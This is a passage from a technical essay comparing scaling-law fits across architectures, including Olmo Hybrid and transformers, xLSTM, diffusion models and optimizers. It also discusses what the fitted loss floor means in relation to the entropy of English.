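The team checked its free fits against three finished models. The prediction errors were 0.28 per cent for each 7B model and 1.69 per cent for Olmo 3 32B, which reached a loss of 2.02 against a predicted 2.05. The small errors for the 7B models are impressive because those runs used roughly 200 times the compute of the largest run in the fit and had different learning-rate schedules.

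The fits' predictions are a weaker test of the difference between architectures. An error of 1.69 per cent is 0.034 nats, about as large as the gap between the two 7B models. There was no 32B hybrid, so the check at that size cannot show whether the gap grows or shrinks. For the 7B pair, the fits predicted the direction of the gap correctly and its size roughly.

### The projected savings of 1.3 to 1.9 times

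The team also used the free fits to project how many tokens each family would need to reach a loss of 2.474 nats, the lowest loss in the small-scale study. The last column of the table shows the transformer's tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Transformer tokens | Hybrid tokens | Savings factor (95% interval) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 587.1 billion | 1.32 (0.67 to 4.02) | 777 |
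| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 57.2 billion | 1.57 (1.11 to 2.50) | 30 |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 20.9 billion | 1.68 (0.91 to 3.47) | 5 |
| 13 billion | 21.5 billion | 12.3 billion | 1.75 (0.84 to 4.12) | 1.7 |
| 30 billion | 13.1 billion | 7.2 billion | 1.82 (0.77 to 4.98) | 0.4 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 (0.71 to 5.81) | 0.13 |

The team and Ai2 conclude from these figures that the hybrid's savings grow with model size, from about 1.3 times to about 1.9 times. Only the interval for 3 billion parameters excludes 1, the value that would mean no savings. That row is also the only one where the transformer's tokens per parameter fall within the study's range of 10 to 160.

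The figure of 1.9 times applies to a training run much shorter than anyone would use in practice. A model with 70 billion parameters needs very little training to reach a loss of 2.474, so the projection compares 9.0 billion tokens with 4.8 billion. Chinchilla, which is the same size, was trained on 1.4 trillion. A developer training a model this large wants a much lower loss, and the savings at that loss could be quite different.

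The savings also depend on the choice of fit. For the same target loss, the shared-exponent values give factors of about 1.3 at 1 billion parameters and 1.5 at both 7 billion and 70 billion. The factor still rises at first, because a larger model has a smaller size term and so can reach the target with a larger data term, but it levels off well below 1.9. If the target is the loss that the shared-exponent fit predicts for Olmo 3 7B at the end of its training, the factor is between 0.93 and 1.03, so the hybrid saves little or nothing.

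The savings of up to 1.9 times therefore don't come from the fit that supports the claim of equal exponents. That fit gives the lower B, with intervals that don't overlap, but the savings were calculated from the free fits, where the exponents differ. In the free fits, the transformer's larger α also makes it the more parameter-efficient family at large token counts, but this advantage disappears when the exponents are fixed.

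The full-scale training run provides a more direct measurement. Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3 7B's loss on a web text collection with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a factor of 1.5. It matched Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49 per cent fewer, a factor of 2. Across six other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 19 to 58 per cent. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the co-author Nathan Lambert put the gain in training efficiency at about twofold, which matches the MMLU result but exceeds the factor of 1.5 for loss.

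Fewer tokens meant correspondingly less compute in this case, because the team had reduced the hybrid to about the size of the transformer. A hybrid with the same width as Olmo 3 7B would have had 7.7 billion parameters. Removing two of its 32 heads reduced it to 7.0 billion, against 6.8 billion for the transformer, and made it train slightly faster than the transformer in early tests.

### Why greater expressive power might lower B

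The team starts its explanation with expressive power, the range of computations that an architecture can represent. Attention is good at retrieving an exact item from earlier in the text. Recurrent layers are good at state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes, such as the position of pieces on a chessboard. The team proved, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a hybrid can represent some tasks that neither kind of layer can represent alone.

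It is not obvious why this should help with ordinary text. To connect the two, the team extended the quantization model, an earlier and highly simplified explanation of scaling laws. It works as follows:

1. Predicting text consists of many separate tasks, and each token draws on exactly one of them. The k-th most common task has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).
2. A model learns tasks in order of frequency. Each takes C parameters to store and T relevant tokens to learn, and learning it lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ.
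3. A model with N parameters has room for N/C tasks. The tasks it has not learned account for a share of the text proportional to (N/C)^−α, so the loss falls as N^−α.
4. With D tokens, a task is learnable if it has come up at least T times. The number of learnable tasks grows as (D/T)^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^−β, where β = α/(α+1).

The extension assumes that an architecture cannot properly express a random fraction ε of the tasks. An inexpressible task may need more parameters (C′) or more tokens (T′), for instance because the model has to memorize common cases instead of learning a general rule. Learning it may also lower the loss by a smaller amount (Δ′). The floor and the data coefficient then become

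E = L₀ − (1−ε)Δ − εΔ′

B ∝ (1−ε)Δ·T^β + εΔ′·T′^β

where L₀ is the loss on a task the model has not learned. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε. The exponents depend only on how common the tasks are in the text, so a change of architecture leaves them alone.

The effect on B depends on how inexpressible tasks behave. Suppose α is 0.25, so that β is 0.2, and that switching to a hybrid cuts the share of inexpressible tasks from 20 to 10 per cent.

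| Assumption about inexpressible tasks | Floor E | Coefficient B |
|---|---|---|
| The model can learn them fully, but needs 100 times as many tokens | unchanged | 12% lower |
| The model can never learn them | lower | 12.5% higher |

The first version happens to reproduce the measured difference in B. The second version is close to the intuition in Ai2's March announcement that inexpressible tasks add to the irreducible loss. This second version implies a lower irreducible loss and a higher B, the opposite of the shared-exponent estimates. In both versions, the loss falls as expressive power rises.

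The team chose the first version because it fits the estimates best, and noted that more precise values of E could change the choice. The lower B therefore does not independently confirm the theory. The theory in general predicts a lower loss for the more expressive architecture, but only some versions predict a lower B.

The prediction about exponents also assumes that common and rare tasks are equally likely to be inexpressible. If rare tasks were more often inexpressible, the hybrid's advantage would grow as the models reached them, which could look like a difference in exponents over a limited range of scales.

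The shared-exponent fit also doesn't match the theory, in which β = α/(α+1). Under that relation, β is always smaller than α, and an α of 0.22 implies a β of 0.18, but the fit sets both to 0.22. In the free fits, β is smaller than α for the transformer and the hybrid but larger for pure GDN, though the intervals are wide enough to allow the theoretical relation in all three. The team derived the laws for parameters and tokens separately and warns against relying on the exact coefficients and exponents.

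### Does expressive power explain the hybrid's lead?

The team used small programming tasks to test the link between expressive power and performance. In the hardest one, a program swaps a set of pointers many times and then uses one of them to look up a bit, so a model has to combine state tracking with recall. With 128 swaps, the hybrid scored 100 per cent, pure GDN 64 per cent and the transformer 54 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

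The hybrid's success depended on negative eigenvalues in the GDN layers, which let the contents of the memory change sign as well as fade. Without them, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent. Removing them made little difference to language modelling, though it should have hurt if this kind of expressive power were behind the better scaling. On a set of mathematics, code and question-answering tests, the 1-billion-parameter hybrid averaged 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them.

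The team acknowledges that this may conflict with the theory and suggests that GDN may have some other benefit. One possibility is more stable training, since spikes in the size of the training updates became more frequent over the Olmo 3 7B run but stayed rare in the hybrid's. It is also unknown whether GDN without negative eigenvalues is still more expressive than a transformer. Hybrids built with Mamba2, a less expressive recurrent layer, did worse than the GDN hybrids at every size, which fits the theory better.

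Ai2's later *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared the two 7B models on different kinds of tokens. The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 nats lower on content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and about 0.02 nats lower on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage nearly vanished where the next token repeated a passage from earlier in the text, and it shrank as the repeated passage got longer. It also vanished on closing brackets but not on opening ones.

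Attention is enough in both exceptions, since a model can look back to copy the repeated word or find the matching bracket. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) suggests that the hybrid gains most where the prediction depends on a changing situation in a story, program or document. This is consistent with the idea that state tracking matters, but the study did not directly test state tracking in natural text. Standard formal benchmarks for state tracking cover only the special case of a fixed set of objects, whereas natural text keeps introducing new people and things.

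Ai2 concluded that a single average loss is too coarse to compare the transformer and the hybrid. When it scored three of the 1-billion-parameter models on separate groups of tokens, the hybrid did best on non-repeated content words, while pure GDN did worse than both other models on repeated tokens. An evaluation set with more repetition would therefore show a smaller gap between the transformer and the hybrid, and the fitted coefficients E, A and B would change even if the models stayed the same.

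## Do other architectures change the exponents or only the constants?

The Olmo fits did not establish whether the hybrid and the transformer have different exponents or only different coefficients. Other researchers have tested this for recurrent networks, diffusion models and modified transformers, often with more compute or a larger difference between the designs. Most found exponents too close to tell apart, though a few found differences that grow with scale.

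### What each outcome would mean

If a family always splits its compute optimally, the additive law reduces to L = E + K/C^p, where p = αβ/(α+β) and K combines the other constants. Suppose two families have the same floor E, with C measured in units of 10^18 FLOPs.

If the families differ only in K, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at 10^18 FLOPs as at 10^26. With p = 0.15, a family with K = 1.5 needs (1.5/1.4)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.58 times the compute of a family with K = 1.4 to reach the same loss.

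If the exponents differ, the factor depends on scale. To match a rival that has constants K₂ and p₂ and uses compute C, a family with constants K₁ and p₁ needs

(K₁/K₂)^(1/p₁)·C^(p₂/p₁)

so the ratio of the two budgets grows as C^(p₂/p₁ − 1), without limit. Two made-up laws show what this can do:

- Family 1: L = 1.80 + 1.50/C^0.15
- Family 2: L = 1.80 + 1.70/C^0.17

| Compute of family 2 (FLOPs) | Loss of family 1 at the same compute | Loss of family 2 | Compute family 1 needs to match family 2 |
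|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.300 | 3.500 | 0.43 times as much |
| 10^20 | 2.552 | 2.577 | 0.80 times |
| 10^22 | 2.177 | 2.155 | 1.5 times |
| 10^24 | 1.989 | 1.962 | 2.7 times |
| 10^26 | 1.895 | 1.874 | 5.1 times |

The curves cross at about 5×10^20 FLOPs. A team that trained both families up to 10^20 FLOPs would see family 1 ahead at every budget and would wrongly choose it for a run of 10^24 FLOPs. Past the crossing, the difference in loss never exceeds 0.03 nats and shrinks again as both families approach the loss floor, but the compute saved by using family 2 keeps growing.

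The saving also changes with scale if the families have different loss floors. At large enough scale, the family with the lower floor has the lower loss whatever the exponents are, so a growing advantage doesn't prove that the exponents differ.

### Why many researchers expect fixed exponents

The common view is that changing the architecture mostly changes the constants. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a large study of machine translation, is an early source for this view. Most of the changes it tested to the training setup only multiplied the scaling curve by a constant and hardly altered the exponent, so a weaker setup could match a stronger one with more data.

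Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents follow from features that nearly all current language models share. They divide the reducible loss into three parts:

- **Training time.** The loss falls as the cube root of training time, because of the softmax function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. With one pass over the data, the same holds for the number of tokens, so β = 1/3.
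- **Width.** A model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting error falls as 1/width.
- **Depth.** Layers make similar small corrections, and their errors average out. The resulting error falls as 1/depth.

The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to N^(1/3), so α is also 1/3 and the loss at the best split falls as C^(−1/6). In that case, architecture and data affect only the coefficients, which determine the best model shape and the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

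Besiroglu's team found exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 for Chinchilla, which are close to 1/3. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their predicted values in their main fits to the Chinchilla and Pythia models, so those fits show that the data are compatible with the theory but don't rule out other exponents. None of these tests changed only the architecture. The Olmo study did, and five of the six 95 per cent intervals from its fits with free exponents exclude 1/3. The theory describes large, well-trained models, so the small Olmo models may not be a fair test of it.

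In the theory from Merrill's team, architecture also doesn't affect the exponents, which depend on how common different tasks are in the training text. In Liu and Gore's theory, such details of the data mainly affect the coefficients.

### xLSTM against the transformer

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of a recurrent design with the transformer. xLSTM is a modern recurrent network whose compute grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas the compute for attention grows quadratically. The study covers 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers built like Llama 2, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Both families used the same web text, tokenizer and training recipe, but the recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, and this may have favoured xLSTM.

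One set of runs used a grid of model sizes with 22, 44, 110, 220, 550, 1,100 or 2,200 tokens per parameter. xLSTM had the lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. To these runs the team fitted a law with an extra parameter γ:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

This is the additive law when γ = 1. The team found that letting γ vary improved the fit. They obtained ln A = 16.22, ln B = 17.31, ln E = 0.11, α = 0.73, β = 0.67 and γ = 0.24 for xLSTM with a Huber threshold of 0.001.

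These values of α and β are about twice Chinchilla's, but that does not mean xLSTM improves twice as fast. With unlimited data, the loss above the floor falls as N^(−αγ), and αγ is only 0.18. The corresponding data exponent, βγ, is 0.16. The fitted floor is 1.12 nats, and it ranged from 1.07 to 1.20 as the team varied the Huber threshold. Neither the exponents nor the floor can be meaningfully compared with those from an ordinary additive fit.

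For a direct comparison of the two families, Beck and colleagues fitted L = λ/C^η separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Value of η at a ratio of | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The transformer's fitted exponent η is slightly larger at every ratio, but the table could reflect a difference in constants alone. These fits have no floor, so each η is a true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. xLSTM has the lower loss and so the smaller reducible share, which would give it a smaller η even if the true exponents were equal. The transformer would eventually overtake xLSTM if the fitted exponents were the true ones.

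The team also used parabolas at fixed compute to estimate how the best model size grows with the budget. The allocation exponent a was 0.547 for xLSTM and 0.575 for the transformer. The best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer at every budget, but with these exponents the ratio of their sizes would fall by about 12 per cent for each hundredfold increase in compute.

The difference of 0.028 is too small to interpret. If training compute is roughly proportional to ND, the fitted surface for xLSTM implies a = β/(α+β) = 0.48, because γ does not affect the best split between N and D. The two methods applied to xLSTM disagree by 0.07, more than twice the difference between the families. Parabola fits also have the biases that Czech and colleagues measured, and Porian's team changed a by about 0.07 by tuning the optimizer for each model size.

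Part of xLSTM's advantage may have little to do with the constants in L(N,D). When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the best models of both families fell close to a single line, and these models were trained on similar numbers of tokens. The team suggests that xLSTM does better because its recurrent operation needs less compute, which leaves more for a larger model. If so, the saving depends on the length of the training passages, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. When the team repeated the experiments at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, xLSTM's advantage grew with passage length.

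### Diffusion against autoregressive models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore randomly corrupted text, and it can fill in several tokens at once. Masked diffusion corrupts text by blanking out tokens. Uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens, so the model must also identify which tokens are wrong.

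Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained autoregressive models and three kinds of diffusion model on the same text with the same tokenizer, at five compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell with similar slopes for all four. The differences were large constant factors in the compute needed to match the autoregressive loss:

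- masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much compute, or 16 times with the standard training objective
- uniform diffusion needed about 23 times as much
- a design that combines masked diffusion with autoregression needed about 32 times as much when run purely as a diffusion model

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, did find a difference in exponents, but between kinds of diffusion. They tuned batch size and learning rate across 510 runs and five mixtures of masking and random replacement. At the best split, the loss fell as C^(−0.0496) for masked diffusion and C^(−0.0522) for uniform diffusion, and the uncertainty ranges do not overlap. Masked diffusion was 3.2 per cent better at 10^18 FLOPs but only 1.7 per cent better at 10^21, a budget well beyond the fitted runs. If the gap kept closing at that rate, about half a percentage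 point for each tenfold increase in compute, uniform diffusion would catch up at roughly 2.5×10^24 FLOPs.

The two studies may not conflict. Over the 17-fold range of compute that Sahoo and colleagues covered, a difference of 0.0026 in the exponent would change the ratio of the two losses by only 0.7 per cent, so their fits could easily have missed it.

Comparisons of allocation exponents across studies are less informative. For masked diffusion, von Rütte and colleagues estimated a at 0.566 and cite values of 0.514 and 0.634 from two other groups. The group that got 0.634, led by Nie, also trained autoregressive models and got 0.644 for those, so the two kinds of model scaled almost identically within that study. The differences between studies are much larger. Most published values for autoregressive models lie between 0.46 and 0.52, and comparing diffusion values from other studies with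 these could make diffusion seem to call for larger models even if it doesn't.

Diffusion and autoregressive losses are also hard to compare. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a passage, but a diffusion model can reach the same passage by too many routes to add up, so researchers calculate an upper bound on its loss instead. The true loss may be lower by an unknown amount. If this gap is constant across scales, it only raises the fitted floor, but if it shrinks as models grow, the measured loss falls faster than the true loss and the fitted exponent is wrong too. Either way, factors such as 14 and 32 may overstate how far diffusion is behind.

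The limit also depends on the kind of corruption, so Sahoo and colleagues consider losses comparable within one kind of diffusion but not between kinds. Their results for models with 1.7 billion parameters support this. The uniform diffusion model had a worse measured loss than the autoregressive and masked diffusion models, but after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems it solved 65.8 per cent of the test problems, compared with 62.9 per cent for the autoregressive model and 58.8 per cent for the masked diffusion model.

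### Published model families

Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 laws. All five fitted numbers often differed widely between families. This is not strong evidence against fixed exponents, because the families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method, and the fitted numbers can trade off against one another.

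The researchers therefore also tested whether one family's constants could predict another family's losses. They took A and α from an earlier study and estimated only E, B and β from the new family. For OLMo, an earlier model series from Ai2, checkpoints from a single 1-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 1 per cent.

Such a prediction tests the exponent only loosely. In Besiroglu's law, the size term falls by about 0.18 nats between 1 and 7 billion parameters, while a 1 per cent error on a loss of 2.5 is 0.025 nats. If the size term at 1 billion parameters stays the same, any α from about 0.28 to 0.42 would predict the larger model's loss to within 1 per cent.

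Other predictions were much worse. The error for Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model was 37 per cent when the researchers started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 per cent from 13 billion and 15 per cent from 30 billion. Borrowing also failed for T5-Pile, whose models have a separate encoder for the input text.

Choshen and colleagues regard an error of about 4 per cent as the best one can usually expect, and note that different random starting weights alone can change the loss by up to 3.5 per cent. Many design choices make a larger difference than that, but the two finished Olmo models differ by only 1.4 per cent, so a borrowed law with a 4 per cent error could not have ranked them.

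An early comparison on shared data shows how a training plan can imitate a difference in exponents. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven transformers of 111 million to 13 billion parameters on the Pile, a public text collection, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared them with the Pythia models, which are also transformers trained on the Pile, and converted all losses to the same vocabulary. Their own models followed

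L = (C/(5.984×10^22))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

and the table sets three Pythia models against this law.

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Pythia's loss | Cerebras-GPT law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 107 | 6.1×10^21 | 1.720 | 1.690 |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 1.4×10^22 | 1.626 | 1.620 |
| 12 billion | 25 | 2.4×10^22 | 1.582 | 1.576 |

Between the smallest and largest of these budgets, Pythia's loss falls roughly as C^(−0.061) and the Cerebras-GPT law as C^(−0.051). The gap closed because every Pythia model saw about 300 billion tokens, which put the larger ones closer to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Pythia's steeper slope therefore doesn't show that it has the better architecture for large models, and the trend would reverse for Pythia models large enough to have too few tokens. Fitting L(N,D) to both families can separate this effect from a real difference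 in exponents, which fitting loss against compute cannot do.

### When only the optimizer changes

Changing only the optimizer gives a cleaner test of how well separate fits work. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with four newer optimizers in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They trained OLMo-2 and Llama models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

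They began with a free fit for each optimizer. Removing a single run could change the coefficients greatly; for AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The next table shows that the exponents and floors also differed between optimizers. Its last two columns give results from a second method, which expresses each optimizer's advantage as a multiple of the training data.

| Optimizer | α, free fit | β, free fit | E, free fit | Data multiple, OLMo-2 | Data multiple, Llama |
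|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.75 |

In the free fits, AdamW has the highest floor and the largest exponents, and Scion has the lowest floor and the smallest exponents. The Chinchilla refits showed the same trade-off between floor and exponents. Taken literally, these fits would mean that AdamW improves fastest with scale but ends with the highest loss.

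For the second method, the team fitted all five numbers to the AdamW runs and kept them for every optimizer. Each of the others then got only two numbers of its own:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 does as well as AdamW would with twice the tokens, which makes ρ_D easier to interpret than a change in B. The fitted ρ_N was between 0.94 and 1.03 in every case, so the newer optimizers mainly made better use of data.

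Volkova and colleagues tested the two methods by fitting them to models below 1 billion parameters and predicting the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law more than halved the prediction error. This supports sharing exponents to improve predictions from few runs, but it does not show that the exponents are equal, and the extrapolation to 1.5 billion parameters was short. The shared law did worse within the fitted range. For Muon on the OLMo-2 models, the reported fit error rose from about 1×10^-5 to 3×10^-4, so the optimizers differ in ways that the five shared numbers do not capture.

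The data multiples also vary between the two designs, from 1.41 to 2.08 for Muon. A saving that is constant across scales can therefore still differ between architectures and training texts.

### Designs that seem to change the exponent

The clearest exception to the common view is the move from older recurrent networks to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats before fitting, so a missing floor does not explain this result. Using the same method, they found roughly constant gaps between modern and older transformers and between the Adam and SGD optimizers. This suggests that refining the transformer changes the constants, while replacing an architecture that uses context poorly can change the exponent.

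A more direct challenge comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They found that fairly small changes to a transformer also give savings that grow with compute. They divided the network into an opening stage, a core and a closing stage, and tested several changes:

- **Boundary operator.** Before the core and before the closing stage, the model rescales its internal vectors and adds back the output of the opening stage. This leaves the number of parameters and the compute unchanged.
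- **Second core.** The model runs two cores in sequence, with the operator before each.
- **Growth.** The model starts with two cores. Partway through training, the researchers copy them so that it has four.

The table shows how much more compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss.

| Change | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
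| Boundary operator | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| Operator and second core | 1.19 times | 1.34 times |
| Operator and growth from two cores to four | 1.30 times | 1.55 times |

Extra layers alone give a constant saving, while the operator and growth give a saving that increases. The researchers calculated these factors by interpolating between measured losses, so the factors do not depend on an assumed loss floor. As an explanation, they suggest that the later layers of a deep transformer contribute little, and that the operator and growth make more of those layers useful, which matters more as models get deeper.

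Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. When they gave the model with the operator the standard transformer's settings, its growing advantage disappeared, so earlier studies that reused one recipe for every architecture may have missed differences in exponents. Tuning could also create a false difference if it worked better for one design at large scale, although retuning the remaining settings changed the factors by at most 3 per cent.

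They also trained one larger model with growth, using eight times the compute of the largest fitted run, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times the compute at that budget, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs. But they did not train a standard transformer at the larger budget, so the run confirms the forecast for only one design, and the widening gap is untested beyond 10^20 FLOPs.

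Exceptions exist outside language modeling too. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms, where building the right physical symmetries into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

### How strong is the case for fixed exponents?

Much of the support for the common view comes from comparisons that found no difference, which is weak evidence when they could not have detected one. If two families have the same floor, the factors that Chen and colleagues measured imply that the compute exponent p is only about 2 per cent larger with the boundary operator and 4 per cent larger with growth. A 4 per cent difference would be undetectable in the free fits to Olmo 3, where the 95 per cent interval for α alone runs from 0.14 to 0.34, and in the comparison of xLSTM with the transformer, where the choice of fitting method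 has a larger effect.

Differences this small hardly affect predictions near the fitted range, which helps explain why shared exponents work well there, but their effect grows over long extrapolations. An exponent 4 per cent larger would turn a saving of 1.55 times at 10^20 FLOPs into about 2.4 times at 10^25. For modern transformer-like designs, the evidence therefore supports assuming nearly equal exponents over one or two orders of magnitude of compute, but not expecting the same saving at a scale thousands of times larger.

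## What does the fitted floor measure, and how does the training text change the fit?

The floor E has mattered so far mainly because it trades off against the exponents. Many readers also take it as a measure of how unpredictable language is. If they are right, two architectures tested on the same text should have the same floor.

### Entropy, best reachable loss and fitted constant

People use E to mean three different quantities:

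- the entropy of the text, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probability of every next token
- the best reachable loss, which is the lowest loss that models of a given design could approach with unlimited parameters and training data
- the fitted constant, which is the number that makes the additive law match a particular set of finite runs.

A standard identity links the first two. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the average loss is

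−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

or, in words, cross-entropy = entropy + divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the next word is "yes" with a true probability of 0.8 and "no" with 0.2. The entropy is 0.500 nats. A model that gives the two words 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.592 nats, and the extra 0.092 is the divergence.

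The best reachable loss is therefore the entropy plus the smallest divergence the design allows, so the entropy is a lower bound. The two are equal only if large enough models can match the true probabilities arbitrarily closely. A limited context can prevent this, since a transformer that reads 4,096 tokens at a time cannot use a name that last appeared 5,000 tokens ago, however many parameters it has. Hoffmann's group allowed for this by giving the ideal predictor no more context than the model, and assumed that the remaining gap vanishes as N grows.

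The fitted constant obeys no such inequality. It comes from extrapolation, so it can be higher or lower than either of the other two.

The entropy depends on p but not on q, so it is the same for two families scored on the same passages with the same tokenizer and context length. If E were pure entropy, any difference between their fitted floors would be fitting error. A team that accepts this reading should fit a single E to both families and leave the exponents free, the reverse of the shared-exponent fit for the Olmo models. Volkova's group made the same assumption about the floor when it gave every optimizer the same E.

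If E is the lowest loss an architecture can reach, the floors may differ between architectures. The quantization model from Merrill's team allows for this, because tasks that an architecture cannot express may leave a permanent error. The Olmo runs are inconclusive, because the order of the floors reversed when the team held the exponents fixed.

The training text can also change the floor, even if the test text stays the same. With unlimited data and parameters, a model would learn the probabilities of its training text, which may not match those of the test text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the floor should then be about the entropy of the test text plus the divergence between the two texts. Two families with identical designs but different data mixes would therefore have different floors. The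 finished Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B have different data mixes, although the small models in the fits do not.

### The 1.69 figure

Chinchilla's published floor of 1.69 puzzled some readers on online forums in 2022. One had seen estimates that ideal text prediction would reach about 0.7 and was surprised that the loss in Chinchilla's law never falls below 1.69. The two figures are in different units, 0.7 in bits per character and 1.69 in nats per token.

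Dividing the fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token by ln 2 gives 2.44 bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character. One commenter got 0.595 bits per character by dividing by 4.09, which was actually a number of bits, not characters. Another commenter ran two tokenizers on web text and measured 4.36 characters per token for GPT-2's and 4.18 for one of the same general type as Chinchilla's. These give 0.56 and 0.58 bits per character, so the error made little difference.

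The fitted floor is usually compared with Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the entropy of English, which he made by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. The first commenter found the agreement surprisingly good. The other warned that equating the floor with the true entropy was conjecture, since models of any size might never learn some aspects of language.

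Later refits gave a higher floor. The table converts the published value and two of the refits, using the two measured token lengths and the Llama 3 tokenizer's 4.57 bytes per token.

| Floor, nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character at 4.18 | At 4.36 | At 4.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (published) | 2.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1.82 (Besiroglu's refit) | 2.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
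| 1.91 (Czech's squared-error fit) | 2.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

At 4.18 characters per token, Shannon's range runs from 1.74 to 2.90 nats per token. The published floor of 1.69 is just below that range, and most of the later values are just inside it. But agreement means little, because the range is wide enough to include the actual losses of many finite models. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured a language model's loss at 2.56 nats per token and judged that consistent with Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character. Both 1.69 and 2.56 have seemed to agree with Shannon, though they cannot both be good estimates of the same entropy. Chinchilla's training text also included computer code, so its entropy is not quite that of English.

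Another forum writer compared Chinchilla's law with Kaplan's, which has no floor, after adjusting both to give loss as a function of compute. At 10^20 FLOPs, both curves give about 2.6 nats. At 10^30, Kaplan's gives 0.83 and Chinchilla's gives 1.72. Including a floor hardly changes the predicted loss in the range where researchers had trained models, but the floor dominates the forecast far beyond that range.

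### Does English have a single entropy?

The entropy is uncertain because it depends on how much earlier text the predictor can use. Shannon thought the uncertainty about the next letter levelled off after about 100 letters. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fit a decline in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of preceding letters. If that decline continued forever, the entropy per letter would be zero.

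Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game with four language models in place of people. On C4, a large collection of web pages, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, though more slowly than Hilberg's 1/√n. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline comes from the text. Poetry was harder to predict, but its loss did seem to level off, so the limit may also depend on the genre.

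Lufkin's team studied how the gain from extra context is spread over different distances. If the pattern is the same at every scale, the uncertainty with n units of context is

H_n = H_∞ + K/n^γ

where H_∞ is the limit for unlimited context. (This γ is unrelated to the extra exponent in the xLSTM law.) Each doubling of the context then lowers the loss by 2^(−γ) times as much as the previous doubling did. The team found this pattern in long documents, using models from the Qwen and Llama families. It worked with differences between losses at two context lengths, which cancel the unknown H_∞, much as Videau's group cancelled E.

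The remaining gain can be large even when each doubling of the context length helps only a little. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the latest doubling lowered the loss by 0.010 nats. If the pattern continued forever, all later doublings together would lower it by another 0.043 nats, which is more than the gap between the two finished Olmo models. A floor fitted to models with a fixed context length is therefore at best an estimate of the entropy for that length.

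### From random walks to natural language

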